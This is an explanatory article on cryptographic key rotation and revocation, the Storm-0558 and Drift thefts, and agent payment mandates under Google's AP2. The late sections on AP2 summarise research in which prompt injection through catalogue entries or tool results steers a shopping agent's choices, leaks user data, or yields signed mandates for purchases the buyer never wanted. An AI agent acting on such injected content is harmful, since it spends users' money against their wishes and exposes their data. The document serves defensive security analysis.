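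How Storm-0558 got the key remains unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. Its probable explanation, announced in September 2023, was that the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, a saved copy of its memory had included the key, and staff had moved that copy to a less protected network. The hackers could then have reached the copy through an engineer's account.

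Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a saved copy containing the key. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until 12 March 2024. Microsoft still considers an error of this general kind the leading hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible because Storm-0558 was in the company's corporate network between April and August 2021, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions and did not keep the logs that might have provided it. The Board now advises cloud companies to log all access to signing keys and to keep those logs for as long as each key is in use and at least two years afterwards.

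### What Microsoft says it has changed

Microsoft has since automated rotation in both identity systems. A September 2024 progress report, which TechTarget quotes, announced that a hardware security module service now generates, stores and rotates the keys. Such a module signs on request and is built to keep the private key from leaving it. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that the consumer signing service now runs on confidential virtual machines, which shield a program's memory from the rest of the computer. Microsoft describes these measures as a response to the methods it suspects Storm-0558 used, though the cause has not been established.

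By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 per cent of the enterprise system's signing machines to the same kind of protection. A standard library, which checks that a key is the right one for the account, validated more than 94 per cent of the enterprise system's tokens within Microsoft. The company reported "high coverage" of critical tokens by stateful validation, in which the identity system records each token it issues. A forged token has no record, so a service that checks the records can reject it even if its signature is valid. The Board warns that outside companies that rely on a cloud provider's logins can't use this method.

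Microsoft's latest progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three security objectives as having met their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as significantly advanced. Its summary has no newer figure for signing keys. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a post about the same report, sets a goal of moving critical products to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. This will mean replacing signing keys with a kind that a quantum computer should not be able to break.

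All these figures come from Microsoft, and they measure how widely it has adopted each safeguard, not how well the safeguards would withstand another attack. Automatic rotation does directly address the 2021 failure, because a key no longer stays in service when engineers are too busy or too nervous to replace it.

### Replacing a key without locking anyone out

Engineers had a reason to be nervous. A company can replace a key in a minute, but the many services that check its signatures do not all learn of the change at once. To save time, each keeps a copy of the list of public keys, known as a cache, and fetches a new list only at intervals. A safe rotation allows for this delay:

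1. Publish the new public key beside the old one, and keep signing with the old key.
2. Wait until every cache has refreshed.
3. Start signing with the new key.
4. Keep the old public key on the list until the last signature made with the old private key expires.
5. Remove the old public key.

Suppose that tokens last one hour and caches refresh every 24 hours.

| Time | Action | Consequence of acting sooner |
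|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Publish the new public key | None |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Sign with the new key | Services that had not refreshed their caches would reject genuine tokens |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Remove the old public key from the list | Users with an old token that was still valid would lose access |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Treat the old key as out of use | Some caches would still include the old key |

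Here *c* is the longest time a cache may go without refreshing, and *t* is the longest life of a token. The company removes the old key after *c* + *t*, or 25 hours in this case, and the last service stops accepting it after 2*c* + *t*, or 49 hours. In practice a company would add a margin for slow clocks and services that refresh late.

Everything works after the third step, but the old key stays dangerous until services stop accepting it. Expiry times don't remove the danger, because they limit only the tokens that the company issues, and a thief with the old private key can write any expiry time on a forged token.

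The same arithmetic applies to approvals, where *t* is the longest time an approval remains valid (15 minutes with Schrock's window). If the office manager has signed a mandate that lasts until the end of December, the firm has to keep her old key on the list until then or ask her to sign the mandate again with the new key. Signing again is usually better, because otherwise one long mandate would keep a key in service that the firm wants to retire.

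Before removing the old key from the list, the company should count how often services still use it to check signatures. If the count is above zero after the last genuine token has expired, either a forgotten system is still signing with the key or somebody is forging tokens.

### When a thief has the key

If the company followed the timetable above after a theft, the thief could go on forging tokens for 49 hours, because services would keep accepting the old key during the overlap meant to protect users. The company instead has to remove the old public key immediately, make every service discard its cached list, and sign with a new key. Users must then log in again, because services can't distinguish genuine tokens from forged ones by their signatures and have to reject every token signed with the old key.

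The company has to clear the caches as well as change the published list. Otherwise, a service with a day-old copy of the list would accept tokens signed with the stolen key and reject the company's new ones. To make the change faster, a company can publish the public half of a spare key in advance and keep the private half offline. Every service can then verify tokens signed with the spare as soon as the company starts using it, but the company must still remove the stolen key from every cache.

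Shorter caches also reduce the danger. If services refresh their copy of the key list every 15 minutes, a thief can use a stolen key for at most 15 minutes after the company removes it. But if the server that publishes the list fails, those services can keep working for only 15 minutes, instead of up to a day under the longer setting.

The Board says Microsoft invalidated the 2016 key on 24 June 2023 and had also cleared cached data in its other systems by about 27 June. Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens had stopped working. The 24 June date is hard to reconcile with the Board's statement that Microsoft learned of the forged tokens only on 26 June.

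According to the statement Schneier quotes, Microsoft invalidated every consumer key that had been active before the incident. That was sensible, because a company that doesn't know how one key was stolen can't assume the others are safe. Revocation also helped investigators find the victims. Microsoft no longer signed anything with the stolen key, so any token signed with it came from the hackers, and Microsoft could search its logs for those tokens.

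### How long a key should last

A shorter period of use gives a thief less time to exploit a stolen key. If someone steals a key at a random moment, on average half of its period remains, which is about 18 months for a three-year key and about 15 days for a one-month key. Rotation does little against a fast attacker, as at Chainflip, where a three-day period was still much longer than the thief needed. It also doesn't stop an intruder who stays in the system and copies each new key.

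Revision 5 of NIST's Special Publication 800-57, finalized in 2020, recommends that an owner sign with a private key for at most about one to three years. (A draft of Revision 6 followed in 2025.) The right period depends on factors such as how sensitive the protected material is, how exposed the key is, how many copies exist and how often staff change. Nadia Rahman's yearly renewal as finance controller fits within that range, but Microsoft's key was about seven years old.

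One to three years is too long for a key that sits on a busy server and can sign in the name of millions of people. The Board suggests that cloud identity systems rotate keys automatically and often, for example every month. It also suggests separate keys for separate customers where possible, so that one stolen key exposes fewer accounts.

Rotating keys more often creates more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each manual rotation has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage. A company that rotates once a year should expect one outage in a century, while one that rotates every month should expect one about every eight years. NIST advises that, where people distribute keys by hand, a few well-controlled changes may be safer than many careless ones. By this reasoning, Microsoft's engineers were right to distrust their manual process but wrong to stop it before they had a replacement.

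Automated key removal can also fail. On 15 March 2021, an outage in Microsoft's enterprise identity system stopped people from using Teams, Office 365 and Xbox Live. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why Teams, Xbox Live, and Office 365 went down* reports that engineers had marked one key to be kept for longer than usual during a complicated migration. A bug caused an automated system to remove it anyway, according to The Stack (2021). PortSwigger's *Teams, Exchange Online, and other services were knocked offline* puts the disruption at more than 14 hours. This was probably not the outage that led Microsoft to stop rotating consumer keys, since the Board attributes that one to a manual process, but it shows why an operator might hesitate to retire keys.

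A count of recent signature checks would help here too. Software could prevent this kind of outage by blocking the removal of a key while services still rely on it and alerting a person instead. The alert must have an owner and a deadline, or the old key may stay in place for years.

### Old and new keys that sign together

So far, services have learned about new keys from a list that the company controls. As with a firm's authority record, anyone who can change the list can add their own key. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, removes this weakness by requiring the holders of existing keys to approve replacement keys.

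Each user's computer has a root file, which lists the most trusted keys and the number of signatures required. Suppose version 7 lists keys belonging to Ana, Ben and Chloe and requires two of them to sign. Ana leaves and Dev replaces her, so the publisher prepares version 8, which lists keys belonging to Ben, Chloe and Dev. A computer that trusts version 7 accepts version 8 only if it has signatures from at least two keys on the old list and at least two on the new list.

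The old signatures show that the change comes from people the computer already trusts. The new ones show that the incoming group can produce enough signatures to approve later updates. If the publisher listed three new keys and made a typing error in two of them, an update approved only by the old keys could leave users relying on a group that could never approve another one.

This protection has a gap when the groups overlap. Ben and Chloe are on both lists, so their two signatures satisfy both conditions without Dev's, which leaves Dev's key untested. The publisher can close the gap by asking Dev to sign too, or to prove possession of the key as Rahman did when the firm enrolled hers.

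A computer that has been switched off for a year may still have version 7 when the current version is 10. It fetches versions 8, 9 and 10 in order and checks each against the one before, so the publisher has to keep the old files available. The computer accepts expired files along the way, but the last file must be current.

If a thief steals only Ben's key, Ana and Chloe can sign a new version of the root file that removes it. If the thief steals two of the three keys, he can sign a version that gives himself control, and the publisher has to deliver a new root file by some other route. For this reason, publishers usually keep root keys offline and use other keys for daily work.

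A firm could apply the same rule to its list of payment approvers. The current approvers would sign each change to the list, as would anyone the change adds.

### A protected owner and a replaceable key

*ERC-8391*, proposed in 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, separates lasting authority from the key in daily use. It deals with programs that sign transactions automatically and so need a hot key, one kept on a machine connected to the internet. Hot keys are easy targets, and replacing one can be slow because the service that gave it authority has to agree to each change.

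Under the proposal, the service authorises a small contract on the blockchain once. The contract's owner, ideally a cold wallet or a group of signers with a quorum, names the hot key that may currently act. When the hot key submits a transaction, the contract checks that the key is the current one and passes the instruction on. The service has to recognise only the contract, whichever key is behind it.

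If someone steals the hot key, the owner can revoke or replace it with one transaction. The change doesn't have to wait a day for caches to update, because the contract checks its current record whenever the key is used. A firm could give its invoice agent the hot key and keep the owner's keys on devices that the agent cannot reach. If the agent then lost its key, the firm would not have to negotiate new authority with every service it uses.

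This arrangement makes the owner's keys much more valuable, since anyone who controls them can appoint a hot key. The owner's keys need the protection that Bybit's cold wallet lacked, including a readable screen. A replacement hot key also has the same authority as the old one, and a thief who acts before the owner notices can use all of it.

In the public discussion of the proposal, one participant said that users might replace a key and think they had withdrawn the authority behind it. Another replied that wallets can read the current key from the contract and follow its record of changes. Wallet designers still have to show this information clearly. The participants also mention a broader version by Lido, an Ethereum service, for the automated programs that report data to it.

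The contract can also check a signature on a message that someone else submits. If it compares signatures only with the current hot key, the old key's signatures stop verifying as soon as the owner replaces that key. This is useful after a theft, but it makes it harder for an auditor to confirm two years later that an approval was valid when it was given.

### Checking an approval after its key has gone

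An executor's list of keys should include only those that may authorise something now. An auditor needs a separate archive of retired public keys, recording when each was in use and what powers its owner had at the time. If a firm let its executor use the archive, retired keys would be able to authorise actions again.

Suppose Rahman signs her approval of an £18,000 payment on 3 March 2027, and an auditor examines it in 2032, after the firm has retired her key. The auditor can use the archived public key to verify that her private key made the signature, but not when, since someone who stole the key could have backdated the document.

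A trusted timestamp supplies the missing date. When Rahman signs, the firm's software sends a hash of her signature *s* to a time-stamping authority, an independent service with an accurate clock and its own key. The authority returns

*T* = Sign(authority's private key, *H*(*s*) together with the time).

It never sees the payment. The auditor then checks that:

- Rahman's archived public key verifies *s*
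- the authority's public key verifies *T*, and *T* refers to this signature
- the time in *T* falls within the period when her key was valid, and before any theft
- the authority record in force at that time allowed her to approve £18,000.

If a thief steals Rahman's device on 10 June 2027, the March approval still passes, because its timestamp proves that the signature existed before the theft.

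The authority's key will also expire. Before it does, or before advances in computing make its signatures easy to forge, the firm can obtain a new timestamp covering the document, the signature and the old timestamp. The planned move to post-quantum cryptography makes this important for records that have to last for decades. Someone with a future quantum computer might recover Rahman's private key from her public key, but could not make a forged signature appear to have been timestamped years earlier, provided that the newer timestamp and hash remained secure.

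A timestamp is much less useful when nobody knows when the key was stolen, as with Microsoft's 2016 key. A trusted timestamp from 2022 would prove that a signature existed by 2022, but Storm-0558 may already have had the key by then. An auditor would need separate evidence that the rightful owner made the signature, such as an entry in a log of everything the owner's system signed, kept where a thief with the key could not alter it.

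## The Drift theft and approvals that did not expire

An old approval can still be used even when the key that signed it is current and safe in its owner's hands. On 1 April 2026, thieves used such approvals to rob Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Nobody has reported that an AI agent approved anything. Drift's Security Council held the exchange's administrative powers, and any two of its five signers could act for the exchange.

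Garcia (2026) reported the $280 million figure the next day in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*. Drift's later token-by-token count came to $295.7 million.

### Nine days of preparation

The attack relied on durable nonce accounts, which let someone sign a Solana transaction now and submit it at any later time. Drift published a timeline, which Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* reports:

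| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two linked to council members and two to the attackers |
| 27 March | Drift carries out a planned change of council because one member is being replaced |
| 30 March | A further nonce account appears for a member of the new council, and the attackers now have "effective access" to two of its five signers |
| 1 April | Minutes after Drift makes a test withdrawal of its own, the attackers take over the exchange's administration |

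Blockaid's *$285M Gone* puts the takeover at about 16:05 UTC and describes two transactions, submitted four slots (about two seconds) apart. A slot is the interval in which Solana may add one block. The first transaction created a proposal to hand over control of the exchange and recorded one signer's approval. The second recorded another approval and carried out the proposal. Before the first transaction, there was no proposal on the blockchain for anyone to notice.

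According to the security firm BlockSec, the attackers then used their new powers to drain valuable assets through the exchange's lending system. They added a token called CVT as collateral, inflated its price and relaxed the limits on withdrawals.

Drift found no bug in its programs and no evidence that anyone had stolen a signer's seed phrase, the list of words that can restore a private key. BlockSec thinks that phishing or misleading requests led two members to sign, and Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* also concludes that the attackers misrepresented the transactions. Drift found that the operation had taken six months, according to BitPinas' *Drift Protocol Hack Explained*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a supposed trading firm that shared a code repository with one Drift contributor and urged another to install an app, either of which could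 have infected a device.

The method used to get the signatures matters because a careful signer can refuse a misleading request if the screen is accurate, but a signer with an infected computer may see a false screen, as happened at Bybit. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) attributes the theft to a group affiliated with North Korea and cites confirmation from Mandiant, the security company that investigated. This attribution identifies the likely thieves but does not establish how they got each signature.

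On 22 February 2025, the day after the Bybit theft, the security firm OtterSec (2025) publicly warned that attackers could collect signatures on durable transactions and use them whenever they liked. Drift's first statement after its own theft nevertheless called the attack "novel", as quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

### How an approval can wait

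A Solana transaction normally includes a blockhash, the hash of a recent block. Solana's *Durable nonces* gives the blockhash's lifetime as 150 slots, or between one and two minutes. The limit is meant to prevent replay, but it also makes an unused signature invalid once the blockhash expires.

A durable transaction includes a value from a nonce account instead. (A nonce is a number for one use only, like the one in Schrock's receipts.) Write *v* for the value in the signed transaction, *B*(*t*) for the set of blockhashes from the last 150 slots at time *t*, and *N*(*t*) for the value in the nonce account at that time. The network accepts an ordinary transaction only if

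*v* ∈ *B*(*t*),

and a durable one only if

*v* = *N*(*t*).

*B*(*t*) changes with every block, whatever the signers do, but *N*(*t*) changes only when somebody submits a transaction that advances it. Every durable transaction does this as its first step, so the approval works only once, though it can be used years after it is signed.

The network advances the nonce even when the rest of the transaction fails. Neodyme, another security firm, explains why with the example of someone who signs a transaction that needs 10,000 SOL, Solana's currency, without owning that much. If the transaction stayed valid after failing, anyone with a copy could resubmit it once the signer had enough SOL.

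A signer can cancel a durable approval by advancing the nonce, but only if the signer controls the nonce account. Temporal's *Durable Nonces* describes durable nonces as ones that "don't expire until you say they do", where "you" means the account's nonce authority. This authority must also sign any transaction that uses the account, and may be the attacker.

OtterSec published a way to search Solana for every nonce account that a given key controls. Drift could have run that search for each council member and might well have found the accounts linked to them. The search would not have found an account that the attackers controlled, even if a member had signed a transaction that used it.

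### What a change of council ends

An approval depends on the signer's key, the signer's membership of the council and the policy under which the signer gave it. The key lasts until it is revoked, and the membership lasts until the signer is removed from the list. The policy, such as the number of signatures required, lasts until the council adopts another. The approval itself lasts until somebody uses it, cancels it or lets it expire.

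For example, a council's wallet might require two of five signatures. On Monday, Ada and Ben each sign a durable approval of the same proposal. On Thursday, Ada leaves and a new member replaces her. The following Tuesday, someone submits both approvals.

| | Monday | Thursday: Ada leaves | Tuesday: both approvals arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's key | Works | Unaffected | Still works wherever else people accept it |
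| Ada's membership | Current | Ends | Over |
| Ada's unused approval | Valid | May survive | Fails only if the wallet checks its current list of members |
| Ben's unused approval | Valid | Unaffected | Counts towards the two |
| The old policy | In force | Ends only if the council adopts a new one | Governs the proposal if the wallet fails to check the current policy |

Ada's approval is easier to stop than Ben's because the wallet can compare her key with its current list, which still includes his. Ben may have signed only because Ada assured him that the proposal was genuine, but the wallet cannot detect that.

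The outcome also depends on whether the council keeps its wallet, because approvals that name the old wallet don't work on a new one. Drift's change of council seems to have hindered the attackers, since they needed a signature from a member of the new council three days later. The timeline doesn't show whether their other signature dated from before the change and remained valid, or whether they had to obtain that one again too.

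### The proposal to remove durable nonces

Solana's developers may abolish durable nonces. SIMD-0723, a Solana Improvement Document, would require every transaction to include a recent blockhash. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) reports that the document appeared on 5 November 2026 and was still a draft five days later, with no date for a decision. The change could take effect on 5 May 2027 at the earliest. People could then still withdraw money from their nonce accounts, but nobody could create or advance one, so any outstanding durable approvals would stop working.

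Basis Desk's *Solana Considers Removing Durable Nonces in SIMD-0723* (2026), a machine-written report, says that SIMD-0723 needs approval from both Anza and Firedancer, two teams that write the software Solana's validators run. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) says that removal would wait until a replacement is available, and that users would have about six months to migrate.

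Brooks links the proposal to the theft, but the reasons EconoTimes reports for removing durable nonces concern the network's software and would apply even if nobody had robbed Drift. Durable nonces need special rules for checking transactions and preventing replay. According to the proposal, those rules have caused security flaws and bugs in how validators reach agreement. In June 2022, one bug let the network process a failed durable transaction a second time, and Solana stopped producing blocks for about four and a half hours.

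Custodians, the companies that hold cryptocurrency for clients, use durable nonces for legitimate work, and Anza's original design document, *Durable Transaction Nonces*, cites them as a reason for the feature. Some payments can't be completed within the 90-second limit. Solana's guide to payments gives the example of a finance chief in Tokyo who signs and a controller in New York who approves. Compliance reviews and carrying a signed transaction by hand from an offline computer also take too long. A strict time limit could make custodians less safe if they responded by moving keys from offline devices to connected ones.

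Fireblocks, which provides custody technology to institutions, nevertheless supports removing durable nonces. Basis Desk says it finds them fragile at scale but objects to one of the suggested replacements. Under that proposal, a program on the blockchain would hold authority over each client's account and pass instructions on. Clients would have to move their SOL to new addresses, and lockups would prevent some from transferring control of their staked SOL. Several Solana programs, including Drift's, also reject instructions that arrive through another program, as a safeguard.

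Fireblocks prefers a "transaction envelope", in which an offline key signs a long-lived instruction and a connected machine later wraps it in a new transaction with a recent blockhash. That would suit custodians, but a thief could hold the signed instruction, as the Drift attackers did theirs, unless it had its own expiry date and the signer could cancel it. The same concern applies to Blueshift's *Vector*, one of the possible replacements the proposal lists. With Vector, a signer signs a hash of the transaction offline, and an on-chain program recomputes the hash before it lets the transaction run. Brooks points out that with such programs, the application is responsible for revocation.

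A recent blockhash also limits only how long a signed transaction can wait before somebody submits it. The Drift attackers submitted each approval in a separate transaction. Without durable nonces, they could have submitted the first immediately, and the wallet might have kept that approval on record until they obtained the second. But the proposal to hand over the exchange would have been public in the meantime, and Drift's staff could have seen it.

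### Expiry dates and counters

An organisation can limit its own approvals whatever Solana's developers decide. Suppose each signed approval includes an expiry time *e* and a counter value *c*, and the council raises its counter by one whenever its members or its policy change. At time *t*, the wallet accepts an approval made with key *k* only if

*k* ∈ *S*(*t*), *c* = *C*(*t*) and *t* ≤ *e*.

*S*(*t*) is the set of keys belonging to current members, and *C*(*t*) is the current value of the counter.

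An expiry date stops an attacker from collecting signatures slowly. Suppose two of five members must sign, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each day of deceiving each member, independently of the others. After 30 days, the chance of having deceived at least two is about 39 per cent. If approvals lapse at the end of each day, the attacker has to deceive two members on the same day, and the chance over the month drops to about 3 per cent. Requiring three signatures without an expiry date would reduce it only to about 11 per cent. Expiry helps much less if one false screen can deceive several members in the same hour.

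At Drift, the signature obtained on 30 March was at least 40 hours old when the attackers used it, so under a 24-hour limit it would have expired. The attackers might then have gathered both signatures closer to the day of the theft, but they would have had less time to recover if something failed.

The executor has to enforce the time limit on an approval. In *Extending the Solana signing window for institutional transactions*, Fireblocks asks operators of other applications to extend or remove their own timeouts, because it handles expiry on its side. This works while the transaction stays within Fireblocks' systems, but anyone who obtains a fully signed durable transaction can submit it to the network directly.

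Short expiry also lets a council check that no old approvals remain. OtterSec recommends that members first confirm that none of them has a nonce account. They then sign and submit one at a time, wait two minutes after each signature, and look for unexpected transactions. If none has appeared by then, every earlier signature has expired. This check does not work with durable nonces, because those signatures can remain valid after two minutes.

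A counter handles events that nobody could foresee when choosing an expiry date, such as a resignation. At Drift, it would have voided everything signed before 27 March, including approvals from members who stayed, but not the signature of 30 March. Each member's signature must also cover the counter value. Cancelling the wallet's existing proposals when the council changed would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers' proposal did not exist until 1 April.

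Legitimate approvals also lapse, so a custodian with hundreds of pending payments would have to collect the signatures again every time a signer left. It could reduce the work by applying the counter only to administrative actions and large transfers.

### A delay that anyone can see

An attacker can get past both the expiry date and the counter by deceiving two current members on the same afternoon. A timelock, the delay before execution that Trail of Bits suggested after the Bybit theft, still gives other people time to object. The delay starts only when the approvals reach the blockchain, so it works equally well whether the signatures were collected that day or a month before.

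Drift had no such delay. QuillAudits, a blockchain software auditor, reports that the council set up on 27 March had a timelock of zero, although the exchange held more than $550 million. The takeover took two seconds, which is consistent with that report.

A 24-hour timelock would have left the proposed handover in public view for a day, but someone would still have had to notice it. According to Protos, Drift first warned users of unusual activity at 18:00 UTC, nearly two hours after the takeover, and a pending proposal is much harder to notice than money leaving an exchange. QuillAudits suggests automatic alerts for new nonce accounts linked to signers, changes to the council and transfers of administrative control. The nonce account alert could have gone off on 23 March.

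A proposal to shorten the timelock must itself wait for the full delay. Otherwise, an attacker with two signatures will first set the timelock to zero. It also makes sense to let any single member cancel a pending proposal, even though a hostile member could then obstruct the council's work, because obstruction is easier to repair than theft.

A council sometimes has to act within minutes, for instance to freeze withdrawals during an attack. A timelock can exempt actions that only stop money from moving, and still delay those that transfer control, add new collateral or loosen limits. With that exemption, a timelock is the strongest of these safeguards for rare actions such as handing over an entire exchange. An expiry date is more practical for everyday payments.

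Drift plans to reopen with timelocks and real-time alerts on all critical administrative actions. Signers will have to use dedicated devices and check each transaction outside the main signing screen, and Drift will disable durable nonces for them. Until Solana removes durable nonces, a ban on them will stop an attacker only if the wallet's own code enforces it. That looks feasible, because every durable transaction has to begin with the instruction that advances the nonce, and a program on Solana can read the other instructions in the same transaction, as Vector does. The council's wallet could refuse any transaction that begins with that instruction, and custodians could keep using durable nonces elsewhere.

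## Mandates signed in advance for agents

The thieves at Drift exploited approvals that stayed valid for days, but sometimes a signer wants to approve an action well before it happens. Someone who would buy a pair of shoes if the price fell below $150 can't know when that will happen and may be asleep when it does, so they can sign a mandate in advance. Racioppi designed his mandates for use inside an organisation, but a consumer's mandate also has to be acceptable to a shop and a bank that know nothing about the agent.

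Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. Version 0.1 concentrated on purchases that the buyer approves in person. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the buyer is away. Work on the specification continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* now defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each is open while it contains only limits, and closed once it authorises one exact purchase.

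### One pair of shoes

Suppose Leila wants a particular running shoe in her size, from one shop, for less than $150. She tells her shopping agent and goes away for two weeks.

Before she leaves, the agent drafts two open mandates. The open Checkout Mandate gives the shoe's stock number, a quantity of one and the name of the shop. The open Payment Mandate sets a maximum of $149.99, names the shop and her card, and includes a hash of the open Checkout Mandate so nobody can use it to pay for other goods. Both expire after 14 days. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

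Leila reviews the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker.

AP2 lets Leila sign a mandate with a digital credential from an issuer that shops and banks trust. It also lets the company that provides her agent show her the mandate, ask for her consent and sign with its own key instead of hers. Everyone else then relies on the company's word that she agreed, and Schrock would require a label to show this.

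Nine days later the price drops to $139. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed description of the checkout, *J*. The agent computes

*h* = *H*(*J*)

and puts *h* into a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, which ties both to this basket. Each closed mandate also includes a hash of its open one. The agent signs the pair with its own key, and nobody contacts Leila.

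The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds her card. The provider checks the signatures, amount, payee and card, and issues a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop, which compares *h* with its current checkout and confirms that the item and quantity are within the limits. Finally, the shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. All these checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else.

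The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, so a shop that uses a separate processor does not have to learn that Leila would have paid $10 more.

| Party | Signs | Checks | Can produce in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila, through the trusted surface | Both open mandates | The limits on her screen | Whatever her agent has kept |
| Shopping agent | Both closed mandates | Which open mandates cover the purchase | All the mandates and receipts |
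| Shop | The checkout and a checkout receipt | Shop, item, quantity and current basket | Checkout Mandates and checkout receipt |
| Credential provider, and card network if involved | An error receipt if it refuses | Amount, payee, card and dates | Payment Mandates and payment receipt |
| Payment processor | The payment receipt | That the token belongs to this checkout | Payment Mandates and payment receipt |

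If the shop sends the wrong shoes, its signature on the checkout is evidence against it. If the price was above Leila's limit, the records show which company should have refused. But the mandates don't include her conversation with the agent. If she said she needed the shoes by a certain date and the agent left that out, the records favour the shop.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't specify how long each party must keep its records or how the others can obtain them. A bank that holds only the Payment Mandates can't see what Leila agreed to buy until the shop or her agent supplies the other records. The protocol provides evidence, but the payment networks set the rules on who bears the loss.

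AP2 works alongside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the rest of the purchase. Under UCP, AP2 mandates apply only if both the shop and the shopping platform declare support for them.

### Using one permission twice

Zhou and Zhang's user got two items because two agents each bought one. Under AP2, a single faulty agent could also buy two if Leila listed two shops. It could sign a closed mandate for each shop, and neither shop would know about the other.

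Under AP2, an agent may not sign a second closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and a part of the agent that doesn't use a language model should enforce this. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Relying on the agent for enforcement is a weakness in a protocol that treats the agent as a possible attacker. The credential provider would be better placed to enforce the rule, since both requests for a payment token go through it if Leila uses one card.

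A signed mandate can also reach a shop twice by accident, or the wrong shop. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), four researchers at eBay, point out that agents retry failed requests and run tasks in parallel, and that developers' logs may contain usable mandates. They wrote the paper before version 0.2 appeared.

They propose a verifier that every request must pass through on its way to the shop. It makes two checks besides the usual ones on signature and expiry. For the first, the signed mandate includes a hash of its context,

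*H*ctx = SHA-256(task ∥ agent ∥ merchant ∥ scope),

where ∥ joins the values end to end. The verifier recomputes this hash from the request that has actually arrived, so a mandate for the shoe shop fails at an electronics shop. For the second, the mandate contains a nonce that the verifier accepts only once, using the same kind of atomic check as Schrock's executor.

Lan and colleagues wrote the verifier in Python and tested it with simulated agents and a mock merchant. They tried three attacks with many requests arriving at once: repeating a mandate in the same context, replaying it in another context and redirecting it. A comparison verifier checked only signatures and expiry.

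| Result | Comparison verifier | Proposed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped (*N* = 5,000) | 0% | 100% |
| Legitimate requests refused | Not applicable | 0% |
| Average delay at 10,000 transactions a second | Not reported | About 3.8 ms |

They also tested the two checks separately and found that each stops a different class of attack, so a verifier needs both.

The design almost guaranteed the results of 0 and 100 per cent, because the comparison verifier lacked the checks that stop these attacks. The experiment shows that the new checks work under load and add little delay, at least with a mock merchant. It does not measure how often real agents repeat or misdirect a mandate.

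Legitimate retries are harder than the results suggest. The verifier marks the nonce as used before the shop does anything. If the shop's server then crashes, a second attempt with the same mandate looks like a replay. The agent needs a new closed mandate, but AP2 allows one only after a rejection receipt, which a crashed server may never send. The agent therefore needs a way to check whether the first payment went through.

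The verifier must also store each nonce until the mandate expires. At 10,000 purchases a second, it would hold 600,000 nonces if mandates lasted a minute, and about 12 billion if they lasted 14 days. It makes sense to apply the single-use rule to the closed mandate, which the agent creates at the last moment, and to have that mandate expire soon after.

Version 0.2 of AP2 has narrowed the gap. In its current examples, each closed mandate identifies its intended recipient and includes a nonce. The comparison verifier therefore no longer represents AP2 fairly, provided that recipients record the nonces they have seen.

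### Attacks before the signature

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a later security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, catalogues 48 threats across five ways of deploying AP2 and rates eight of them High in at least one. The researchers found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built a testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight threats.

If the cryptography is sound and every company follows AP2's rules for it, an attacker has to influence what the agent reads before anyone signs, such as catalogue entries, messages from other agents or tool results. The agent can then end up with a validly signed mandate for a purchase the buyer never wanted.

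*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested prompt injection on a version 0.1 shopping agent. According to Aviv and colleagues, it showed that malicious content could change how the agent ranked products and leak the user's data. Users approved each step in version 0.1, so a buyer who signs every purchase can still be choosing from a list that an attacker arranged.

Both teams worked on test systems, so their results show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are. AP2's documentation says that an attacker may trick an agent into a poor choice, but that the limits in the mandate bound the damage. How much protection this gives depends on how strict those limits are.

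### "Running shoes under 150 dollars"

Suppose Leila gives her agent just this instruction. AP2 limits goods through a list of stock numbers and has no standard field for "running shoes", so the agent searches a shop and lists 60 shoes in her size. Leila recognises a few of the names on the trusted surface and approves the list.

The agent buys a pair of sprinting spikes for $148 in a final sale. Leila is training for a road marathon.

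| Condition | Purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved shop | On the list | Passes |
| Approved item | One of the 60 stock numbers | Passes |
| Quantity of one | One pair | Passes |
| At most $149.99 | $148 | Passes |
| Suitable for roads | No | Nobody checks |
| Returnable | No | Nobody checks |

Because the limit applies to the whole payment, the same mandate would block a good pair of road shoes at $145 plus $8 delivery, even though Leila would probably have paid the extra $3.

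The mandate permits the spikes, which she would not welcome, and does not permit the $153 purchase, which she would. If she cuts the list to three shoes she knows, she prevents most of the unwanted purchases but also rules out any good shoe that goes on sale next week. Zhou and Zhang's condition, that the controls allow nothing outside the written policy, is met throughout, so the problem lies in the policy itself.

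AP2 lets a shop bring the buyer back to confirm a purchase if it is unsure what she wants, for instance because she didn't ask for a specific product. This mandate lists specific products, so the shop has no obvious reason to be unsure. It also has a reason not to bring her back, because it wants the sale.

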